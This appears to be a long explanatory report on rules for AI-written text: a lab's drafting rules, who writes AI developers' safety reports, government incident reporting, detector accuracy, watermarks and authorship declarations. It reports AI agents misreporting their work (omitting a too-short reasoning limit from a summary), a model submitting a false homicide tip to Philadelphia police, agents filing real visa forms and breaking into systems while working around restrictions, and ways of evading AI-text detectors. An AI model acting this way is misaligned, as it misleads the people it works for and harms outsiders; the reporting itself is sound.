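Hewitt argues for starting without AI because an AI draft influences the final text too strongly, even after heavy editing, and because writing exposes gaps in the writer's understanding. A student who writes out the mathematics of an experiment by hand, then finds that the code does something different, has discovered either a bug or a misunderstanding. If AI produces the mathematics from the code, the two will probably match, and nobody will notice if the code does not do what the student intended.

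The group also has a "first-follow-up rule". Anyone presenting work must know it well enough to answer a labmate's first reasonable question without consulting an AI assistant. For example, members should know how long a model was allowed to reason before answering, because an agent might set a limit of 500 tokens in an experiment that needs thousands and then leave this out of its summary. They don't need to know everything. Hewitt admits to having no idea when the programming language Python clears unused data from memory while a model runs.

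The first-draft rule is hard to enforce, because a finished Slack message looks the same whether or not its author followed the rule. The follow-up rule is easier to enforce, since any labmate can check it by asking a question. It works better in a small group that meets every week than in a company where most readers never meet the author.

### The bug an agent fixed

In Hewitt's best example, an agent finds and fixes a bug in a student's code. The bug involves RoPE, a method of telling a language model where each word is in a text. The agent reports the fix along with new results, and the student tells Hewitt that the bug wasn't a big deal.

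Hewitt then has to decide whether to trust the group's earlier results. Suppose the group had already run ten experiments, two of them on long documents. If the bug affected only words late in a long document, the group needs to repeat those two. If it scrambled the position of every word, all ten are suspect. If the agent introduced the bug that morning, none are. A student who had tracked down the bug would probably know which of these was true, but Hewitt can't tell from the words "not a big deal" whether the student did that or is only repeating the agent's summary.

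The student could write the message unaided, satisfying the first-draft rule, and still know nothing about the bug. The follow-up rule addresses this, because "Which results did it affect?" is an obvious first question. Under Hewitt's policy, a student who can't answer has to go back and find out what the bug was.

The example also shows why it matters whether AI did the work or only wrote it up. If the student did the work and AI wrote it up, the student can recognize a false sentence from memory, much as a police officer who was at an arrest can correct a draft made from the recording. If the agent did the work and the student has to explain it, the student must first learn what happened. If the agent does both and the student just forwards the result, Hewitt receives the agent's description of its own work under the student's name, and everything the group knows about the work comes from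 the agent.

If Hewitt questioned the agent instead, Hewitt would be doing the checking for every student in the group, even though the agent may explain the fix more clearly than a student would and anyone can read the changed code. Making students understand each important fix takes up some of the time the agent saved. That seems worthwhile when the fix could affect earlier results, but wasteful for a misspelled label on a chart.

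### Who writes AI developers' safety reports

AI developers face a more serious version of Hewitt's problem, because the AI that helps with an investigation may also be its subject. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long account of the model's abilities and behavior in tests. Some companies also publish risk reports, which argue that the danger from their models is acceptably low, or explain why it is not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a schedule of one system card for each model release and a risk report every three to six months.

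If a model had hidden goals, a risk report it drafted about itself would be poor evidence that it was safe. The model might leave out an unfavorable test result or make it sound better than it was. A reader might not notice this unless they had run the tests themselves.

Readers can't always tell how much AI contributed to the writing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) announces an assessment of whether the company's models might sabotage its work or otherwise cause serious harm on their own initiative. The announcement names four authors and two internal reviewers, so readers know whom to question, but it does not mention whether AI helped to write the report.

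Outside reviewers have checked these reports by examining the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other material. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found weak reasoning in several places and some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR's summary does not discuss who or what wrote the report, and the reviewers could find these faults without knowing.

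A report written entirely by people can still depend on AI for its facts. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR. The July count was therefore wrong regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the disclosure.

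Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them, so a rule that only people may do this work would leave most of it undone. A more practical rule would require developers to state which findings rest on an AI's reading and how people checked it. Anthropic did the first in its September report, which is more useful to readers than knowing whether AI polished the prose.

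### Incident reports to governments

Neither California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, nor the EU's code of practice for such models appears to require humans to write incident reports.

SB 53 directs California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The list does not include an author, a signature or even a contact person. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

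SB 53 is a responsibility rule, but it applies to companies. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also requires them to publish a transparency report before releasing a new model, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that this report can be part of a system card. A company that let AI write a false system card could therefore be liable for it. A lawyer who signs a court filing, by contrast, is personally answerable for it, so one particular person has a reason to read it.

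The EU's code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show compliance with the AI Act in some other way. The code calls for more detail about an incident, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit focused on AI risks. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The summary lists no rule about who must write the reports or updates.

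Requiring a person to write the first report could do harm if it delayed a warning due within 24 hours. A rule like Hewitt's follow-up rule is more useful to officials. Officials who ask whether the same fault affected earlier models need to reach an employee who understands the incident, whether or not that employee wrote the report.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a report of its own to the Philadelphia police, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It filled in the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police department website where people can submit tips about open homicide cases. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", named the area around a street mentioned on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

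The model had seen nobody, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the web page did not describe a perpetrator. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

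The police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. The department did not explain why. If the filter reacted to something incidental, such as how the model filled in the form, a similar tip might get through.

A tip form is designed for human senders. Police know that some people lie or misremember, but "I recall seeing" normally means there is a person a detective can find and question. In this case there was no witness, and a detective who took the tip seriously could have spent days looking for one while a family waited for an answer.

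A rule against AI-written tips would be a poor remedy. A frightened neighbor who speaks little English might use a chatbot to write a true account, and the police would want to read it. They need to know whether a person saw something, so it would be better to post a notice that tips must come from a person with information about the case. The model might have followed such a notice, since its instructions didn't mention forms. But in most of the other incidents Anthropic disclosed with this one, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

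Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The department called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Reporting within nine days of discovery would have met SB 53's ordinary 15-day deadline for critical safety incidents, although a tip that ended up in spam probably wouldn't count as one. Anthropic described the effects of all the incidents in its October report as minimal, which seems right for this tip. But the police could not have known that in July, because nothing on the form identified the sender as an AI.

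Anthropic's models have sent forms to the State Department as well as the police. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that AI agents sent 20 unfinished visa applications to the department's real website in May and August, when practice versions of the site would not load. Cross also reports that a White House task force responded by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorized behavior by their agents and cooperate with law enforcement.

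## How far AI-written text can be detected

The best commercial detectors now recognize nearly all text written entirely by AI, and they almost never flag text that a person wrote unaided. They are less reliable when a person wrote the text and AI then polished it, so they are more useful for enforcing a ban on AI than a rule that lets AI correct the language.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

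Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word of a text is. AI programs mostly pick likely words, and people make odd choices more often, so predictable text is more likely to be flagged as AI-generated. The simplest of these detectors, LogLikelihood, averages the logarithms of the words' probabilities and flags any text above a threshold. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use a second model to measure how surprising the words are compared with others an AI might have chosen. All three detectors are free. They can also rate a person's writing as predictable if it is plain and conventional.

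Trained classifiers learn from examples. Pangram's developers collected human-written texts, had AI write a close counterpart to each, and trained a neural network to tell them apart. Because the paired texts are so similar, the network has to learn from differences in the writing. The network's score comes with no evidence that anyone can check, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. A plagiarism checker, by contrast, can show the copied source.

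A classifier may also fail on AI models that were missing from its training. Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on peer reviews several times, leaving out a different model each time. When they left out a Llama model, the classifier missed up to about one in seven of that model's reviews. When they left out a Qwen model, it detected all of that model's reviews but flagged 11.5% of the human-written reviews that Qwen had only polished.

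### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the AI's maker builds into the text as the model writes. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known scheme in which software divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word, using a secret rule that depends on the preceding text. The model is then more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice, because several words would usually fit.

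Anyone who knows the rule can count the green words. If each list holds half the vocabulary, 200 words by a person should include about 100 green ones. The chance of 140 or more is below one in 100 million.

European law has made watermarks much more common. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires AI providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promised to mark text from every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August. Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced watermarks in October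 for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU.

These marks are little help in enforcing a rule that allows AI only for polishing. Claude's mark may appear on text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). If a witness wrote an affidavit alone and had Claude correct the commas, the mark could look the same as if Claude had written it all. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that the Act exempts proofreading.

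A missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text either. The writer may have used a model that doesn't add one, and Claude's may be undetectable if the text is short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing. Jonas Geiping, who studies watermarks, told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing can remove a watermark, but that lightly editing a long document is usually not enough. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that a person could also forge the green-list watermark, making human writing appear AI-generated.

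### Fifty thousand peer reviews

To find out whether detectors can enforce the rules on AI in peer review, Saha and colleagues assembled 50,156 reviews with different amounts of AI help. They started with 3,499 that people had written for computer science conferences between 2013 and 2017, before ChatGPT. They had AI models write new reviews of the same papers, expand the main points of the human reviews, or polish the originals.

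The table gives the share of reviews that three of the five detectors labeled as AI-generated. All rows but the last cover the harder part of the collection, for which the researchers used newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a wider range of prompts.

| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| By AI, from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
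| By AI, with added advice on good reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
| By AI, from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| By a person, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| By a person alone | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

In the first two rows combined, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero caught 98.3% and 95.8% of the fully AI-written reviews, respectively. Fast-DetectGPT was the best of the three free detectors. Binoculars caught only about 22% of the reviews.

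The fourth row matters most for polishing-only rules. To make sure these reviews were only polished, the researchers gave the AI the review but not the paper, and discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. They also checked by hand that the reviews the commercial detectors flagged contained no new technical content. The 3.1% and 3.4% are therefore true errors.

The risk of a wrong flag depended heavily on which AI polished the review. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 but 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. GPTZero flagged 1.3% and 9.2%, respectively. A reviewer who picks a chatbot to correct their English has no way of knowing this. Grammarly, a program that suggests corrections, was safer. When the researchers accepted all its suggestions on 100 reviews, Pangram labeled none of them as AI-generated and 11 as mixed.

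With looser instructions, the AI sometimes added opinions that weren't in the reviewer's draft. This happened when the researchers attached the paper, didn't explicitly ask the AI to preserve the content, or allowed a generous word limit. One reviewer had written that a paper's results "look good" while admitting to not being an expert. The "polished" version began "Decision: Reject" and asked for more experiments. A reviewer who submitted that version without reading it closely would have unintentionally broken a rule that allows AI only for polishing.

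### Why the same error matters more under one rule

Flagging an AI-polished review as AI-generated is a mistake if the rule allows AI only for polishing, but it correctly identifies a violation if the rule bans AI entirely. Under a ban, only reviews written without AI can be wrongly flagged, and Pangram flagged none of those in this test.

But detectors can miss many violations of a no-AI rule. Both commercial detectors have a "mixed" label, which an organizer enforcing a complete ban would presumably count as a violation. Even so, Pangram would miss 74.7% of the AI-polished reviews because it labels them as human-written. GPTZero would miss only 10.5%, but it wrongly labeled 1% of the unaided reviews as AI-generated. A ban enforced with Pangram would mainly catch reviewers who had AI write the review, and the polished reviews it misses are the least important violations for a conference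 that wants to know whether someone read the paper.

Counting "mixed" labels can also lead to more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors had very low false positive rates when only the "AI" label counted, but Pangram's was much higher when "mixed" counted as well. Each applicant submits several essays and so has several chances of being wrongly flagged.

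Rewriting can lower detection under either rule. Pangram labeled 100% of fully AI-written reviews as AI-generated, but only 44.6% after commercial software reworded them to look human. It labeled another 48.2% of the reworded reviews as mixed, so an organizer enforcing a ban would still have caught 92.8%. The reviews went through the software only once, and Saha and colleagues warn that a more determined reviewer could probably evade detection more often.

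### How many accusations are wrong

A false positive rate of 3.1% doesn't mean that 3.1% of accusations are false. That share also depends on how many people broke the rule. The share of flags that are correct is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of texts that break the rule, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate.

Suppose a conference allows reviewers to use AI only for polishing, and it receives 1,000 reviews. AI wrote 100 of them, and people wrote the other 900 and used AI to polish them. If Pangram flags 98.3% of the AI-written reviews and 3.1% of the polished ones, it correctly flags about 98 reviews and wrongly flags about 28, so about 22% of its flags are false.

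If only 20 of the 1,000 reviewers had broken the rule, there would be about 20 correct flags and 30 wrong ones, and 61% of the accusations would be false. The share of false accusations rises as more people obey the rule.

The example assumes that everyone who followed the rule used AI to polish their writing. If only 300 of the 900 had used it and the rest had written without AI, there would be about 9 wrong flags instead of 28, and fewer than 9% of the accusations would be false. Real conferences probably fall somewhere in between, but organizers seldom know how many people use AI to polish. The hidden-instruction test at ICML largely avoided this problem because there was almost no chance of a coincidental match.

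Organizers can use an imperfect detector to estimate how many people broke the rule. In the first example, the detector flags 12.6% of the reviews. Subtracting the 3.1% false positive rate gives 9.5%, and dividing that by the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate (98.3% minus 3.1%) gives the true share, 10%. Elazar and Antoniak made this kind of correction in their study of arXiv after one of their two methods classified 13.1% of computer science review papers from 2020–2022 as AI-generated. The correction gives a conference a reliable total but doesn't show which 28 of the 126 flagged reviewers are innocent.

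### Newer detectors and newer models

Detectors have improved quickly. Shoumik Saha and Soheil Feizi reported in *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) that Pangram flagged 42.6% of human-written texts, and GPTZero 64.7%, after an AI had made only extremely minor edits to them. In the peer-review test, the rates were just over 3%. The two tests used different texts and editing models, so they don't measure the improvement exactly, but so large a drop would be hard to explain if detectors hadn't improved.

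Saha and colleagues used the versions of Pangram and GPTZero available in January 2026. In November, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version, Pangram 4.1, with general-purpose AI models that were simply asked who had written a text. The 36,427 documents included essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none as AI-generated and Gemini flagged one.

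One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs, but Elazar and Antoniak also found no false positives when they ran an earlier version of Pangram on computer science papers from 2020–2022. Zero errors in 9,687 texts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.03%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag at most about 23 of 75,000 conference reviews, roughly the number NeurIPS had in 2025, if nobody had used AI.

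Neither result shows how well AI-polished text can be detected. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on it because their collection labels any text that has passed through an AI as AI prose, even if the AI changed about 2% of the words, while Pangram ignores edits below a certain amount. A conference would have to decide how much AI editing makes a text AI prose before it could say whether a flag was wrong.

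Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with the ideas in each text, which is closer to what a polishing-only rule regulates. In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person in 99.3% of the texts where AI had only written up or edited them. It correctly credited the ideas to AI in 89.2% of the fully AI-generated texts. At those rates, the conference with 100 violators would get about 89 correct flags and 6 wrong ones, so fewer than 7% of its accusations would be false, compared with 22% before.

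This is the most promising result so far for polishing-only rules, but it comes from a small sample of mixed texts, not from a test on one conference's reviews. Performance also varied widely between models. For stories people wrote in their own words from an AI's ideas, Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as AI's in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. A model infers the source of an idea from what people and chatbots typically say, so it might mistake a person's very conventional opinion for an AI's.

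Using these models as detectors could undermine anonymity in peer review. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous ICML reviews from 2020 that had never been public. An organizer who asks such a model whether AI wrote a review could easily find out which colleague wrote it.

Detectors can work poorly in languages other than English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that Binoculars caught only about 15% of the non-English AI text in a benchmark, so they used it only on English web pages. A court or funding agency that works in another language shouldn't rely on results for English text. Errors also varied with the kind of website. A free version of Pangram had fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites, but more on .com sites.

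### A theoretical limit and how long texts get around it

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector can do well if AI and human writing are similar enough. Their result limits a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. A coin toss would achieve 0.5, and a perfect detector 1.

The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, between the two kinds of writing. Take any set of texts, such as all those containing the word "crucial". If 30% of AI texts and 10% of human texts belong to it, the gap is 0.2. TV is the largest gap that any set can produce, from 0 for identical kinds of writing to 1 for kinds that never overlap. The theorem states that

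AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector flags a set of texts, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. The area under the best ROC curve this limit allows is 0.5 + TV − TV²/2. If TV is 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate could catch at most 21% of AI texts.

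The theorem leaves open how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as models improved, and measured smaller distances for larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Text from the AI assistants that people now use still seems to be detectable. A detector that catches 97% of AI texts with almost no false positives implies a TV of at least about 0.97 for those texts. But commercial detectors often miss text from base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, according to *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026).

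Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small total variation distance (TV) matters less when a detector can examine more than one sample. A detector that is right about a single sentence only 60% of the time will be right about 98% of the time if it judges 101 sentences and goes with the majority, provided its errors are independent. As long as human and AI writing differ at all, enough samples will bring the combined TV as close to 1 as desired. The number needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so if that distance is halved, the detector needs about four times as many samples.

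Short texts are the hardest to judge. At NeurIPS, using smaller windows of text lowered Pangram's scores even for papers that ChatGPT had written. A conference can look at all of a reviewer's reviews together, but a court may have only one short affidavit from a witness.

The reply is weaker when errors are not independent. One person's sentences share that person's habits, so if a detector misclassifies someone's natural style as AI, a longer text will only strengthen the false result.

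### Writers in a second language

People writing in a second language are the best-known example of writers whose work detectors mistake for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors widely used in 2023. The detectors classified more than half of a set of essays from an English test for foreign learners as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The learners used a narrower range of words, which made their essays more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the learners' vocabulary, the detectors flagged fewer of the essays.

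More recent evidence shows that results depend heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by second-language writers, each in its original form and after a native speaker had edited it. For the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing.

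Human editing alone also changed the false positive rates. Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. These detectors evidently respond to style as well as origin. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it shows that many detectors fail on second-language writing but not how much worse they do on it than on native speakers' writing.

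Binoculars had the lowest false positive rate, 0.0% on the original manuscripts, but it caught only about a fifth of the AI-written reviews in the test by Saha and colleagues. It may therefore protect second-language writers mainly because it flags very little text.

Park and colleagues did not test commercial detectors, which are the ones conferences use. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, says it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. The paper also cites anecdotal evidence that detectors misjudge autistic writers, a question that seems to have been studied much less.

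A polishing-only rule could put second-language writers at a disadvantage even if the detector treats their unaided writing fairly. They have the most reason to use the permitted help, so they are more likely to be among the 3% or so whom the detector wrongly flags. Translation carries a similar risk. Saha and colleagues used one program to translate human-written reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and another to translate them back. Pangram labeled at least 1% of the resulting reviews as fully AI-generated.

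## Declarations, drafts and questioning as proof of authorship

An organization that can't tell from a text who wrote it can require a signed declaration, inspect earlier drafts, or question the writer about the content. Declarations take little effort, but writers who used AI have good reasons not to disclose it. Drafts, if the writer kept them, can show where the ideas came from. Questioning shows whether the writer understands the text, which is often what the reader needs to know.

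### How often authors declare AI use

BMJ Group, which publishes medical journals, has required authors to disclose AI use since April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that authors had disclosed it in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions by that November. In the surveys they cite, 50–76% of researchers said they used AI. At the JAMA Network's journals, Perlis and colleagues found declarations of AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

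Surveys exaggerate the gap between AI use and disclosure, because a researcher who uses AI may not have used it on a particular manuscript. Detectors give a closer comparison. According to *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector classed 11.2% of articles in *JAMA Network Open* as containing AI text by March 2025, but few authors acknowledged using AI. The same detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in the months before AI writing tools became popular, so false positives explain only part of the difference.

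The most quoted disclosure rate is 0.1%, from *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, which counted 76 disclosures of AI use in 75,172 papers published since 2023. It also estimated that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. The count is probably too low, because it covered only statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections and because open-access papers were easier to obtain for the sample. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) used a random sample of engineering articles that included subscription journals. In 2025, 3.7% of these articles disclosed AI help with writing, compared with 0.43% in the first study's last quarter. Four in five of those disclosures came from Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration.

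Authors seem more likely to answer a question about AI use when the form requires an answer. ICLR required authors to disclose AI use in 2026, and Mohapatra and Pruthi found a statement in 64% of submissions. The conference made an AI-use section compulsory for 2027. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read that section in 160 randomly chosen submissions, and none reported working without AI. Authors reported in 61 of them that AI had helped only with tasks such as wording, translation and literature searches, and in 24 that it had done research work largely on its own.

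AI use grew over that year too, but people probably find it easier to admit using AI when everyone has to answer. Readers may still learn little from the answers, since Mohapatra and Pruthi found one statement repeated word for word in 95 submissions.

### What a missing declaration means

Authors who don't declare their AI use may not be trying to deceive anyone. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* describes a survey of 158 researchers, 70% of whom used AI in their work. Two-thirds of those users did not disclose it in their papers, mostly because they considered the use minor, thought disclosure unnecessary, or didn't know how to disclose it.

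The rules make this confusion likely. Matsubara (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals ask whether AI helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not whether it checked grammar and spelling. An author who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a clumsy paragraph may get back a revised paragraph, and could reasonably classify the help as either revision or a grammar check.

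Declarations and detectors also pick out different papers. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) examined economics working papers and found that only about one in eight papers flagged as AI prose disclosed AI use, and only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use were flagged. Most of the disclosures concerned data or code. A mismatch between a paper's declaration and a detector's result wouldn't by itself prove that anyone had lied.

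Some authors comply without revealing much, which *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) calls "strategic vagueness". At an editors' panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a participant named Glickman said that after many exchanges with an AI, even an honest author may struggle to reconstruct which reasoning was their own.

### The cost of admitting AI use

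People who disclose that they used AI are trusted less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosure reduced trust in every experiment, whether it was voluntary or compulsory. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor was 16% lower when the professor disclosed using AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed using AI was 20% lower. Saying that AI had only proofread the text did not prevent the loss. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* found the same loss of trust in a later experiment and in a replication.

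The penalty can also be financial. *How to Disclose?* (Wang, 2026) found that when the crowdfunding site Kickstarter made creators disclose AI use, projects that involved AI raised 39.8% less and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. Many people who fund creative projects may dislike AI art in particular, so a journal editor might react less strongly.

Scientific readers may be more forgiving of disclosed AI use. Leysen and colleagues gave six AI reviewers 150 ICLR papers and changed only the AI-use statement. No reviewer rated papers significantly lower when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, code or research than when it claimed no AI use. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done everything, and three did so when it described AI as a research agent. They also cite an experiment in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts higher when told how much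 AI had contributed. Nobody seems to have tested how human reviewers treat a disclosure in a real submission.

Authors who fear a penalty for disclosing AI use have to weigh it against the risk of exposure. According to Ober, trust falls further if somebody else reveals the AI use. Suppose admitting it lowers trust in a writer by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 40. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%, and few organizations can detect AI use that often. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) concludes that voluntary disclosure can't work, because the writer is penalized while everyone benefits.

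This burden also falls on honest writers who have followed the rules, including the witnesses in *Godwin v Godwin* if their account was true. Matsubara adds that authors may worry about declaring that they did not use AI, since an editor might wonder why they had left their English uncorrected.

### What a false declaration adds

People can hide their use of AI by saying nothing, but once asked directly, they have to lie to keep hiding it. An organization can punish that lie separately from the AI use. For example, a court in New South Wales can punish a witness who swears falsely that AI did not rephrase an affidavit.

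In the example above, if the chance of exposure is only 10%, the loss from exposure has to exceed 200 points before admitting AI use becomes the better choice. Lost trust alone may not be enough, but a lost grant or a ban might be.

To prove that a declaration is false, an enforcer still needs a chat log, a draft or a match from a hidden-instruction test. Once there is such evidence, a precise declaration makes the case simpler, because nobody has to argue about how much AI use was too much. If the declaration is vague, the writer can say they understood the question differently.

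Researchers have also studied whether signing a declaration makes people more honest. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people cheated less if they signed a statement of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom, and governments adopted the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect in six studies with 5,794 participants. The team included the original researchers. In the 2012 paper's largest experiment, which used car mileage reported to an insurer, they also noticed that the two groups' average mileage differed by more than 15,000 miles before the experiment began. Random assignment of 13,488 customers should not produce such a gap. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, later examined those data in detail, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

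The failed replication tested whether it matters where people sign. The best evidence on whether signing helps at all is an experiment by Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in an online game and reported it for tax. Ten of the 21 honesty oaths tested raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, oaths worked better if they were specific, if people took them just before reporting their income, and if people had to retype them instead of ticking a box.

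A journal could copy this by having authors type "I did not use AI to write any part of this paper" when they submit it, instead of ticking a box to accept its policies. The effect might be smaller than in the game, where telling the truth cost participants only a little money. To avoid lying, an author who has already broken a no-AI rule would have to withdraw the paper or confess.

### Drafts, version histories and keystroke logs

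Drafts and other process records can show part of how a text was written, so a reader doesn't have to rely only on the writer's description. If Monday's draft contains the whole argument and Tuesday's differs only in wording, AI used on Tuesday added no ideas. A rule that allows AI only for polishing depends on telling changes in wording from changes in ideas, which is why NeurIPS asked authors with borderline scores for their drafts. California requires police departments to keep AI drafts, which instead let a reader see what an officer changed.

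A version history records only what happened inside one document. If 800 words appear in a single second, the author may have pasted them from a chatbot or from their own notes. Words that appear one at a time are also inconclusive. Condrey (2026) points out in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that a keystroke log, which records every key press and its timing, can confirm that a person typed a text but not that they composed it.

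Writers can also forge drafts, because they usually hold their own files and can create an "early" draft after finishing the text. A record on somebody else's server is harder to fake, but the organization has to tell people in advance which software to write in.

Better records also intrude more on privacy. A full version history includes everything the writer deleted, such as a lawyer's doubts about a client's case, a price a bidder decided against, or a reviewer's harsher first opinion. A keystroke log also records every pause. Two or three dated drafts reveal much less, but they are easier to forge than a continuous history.

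Honest people who write by hand, dictate or save over old versions will have no draft history to show unless someone warns them in advance. NeurIPS gave no such warning. *Disclosure is not documentation* proposes that researchers record their AI use instead of only declaring it. Notes made at the time would help the authors Glickman had in mind, who can't remember afterwards what the AI contributed. Keeping notes would also take time on every project, including the great majority that nobody questions.

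### Questioning the writer

Universities have long used the viva, an oral examination in which a student answers questions about a thesis. A student who wrote the thesis will usually do well. A student who had AI write it and then studied it carefully may also do well, because the examiners test understanding. An honest author can do badly because of nerves, poor spoken English or having finished the work two years earlier.

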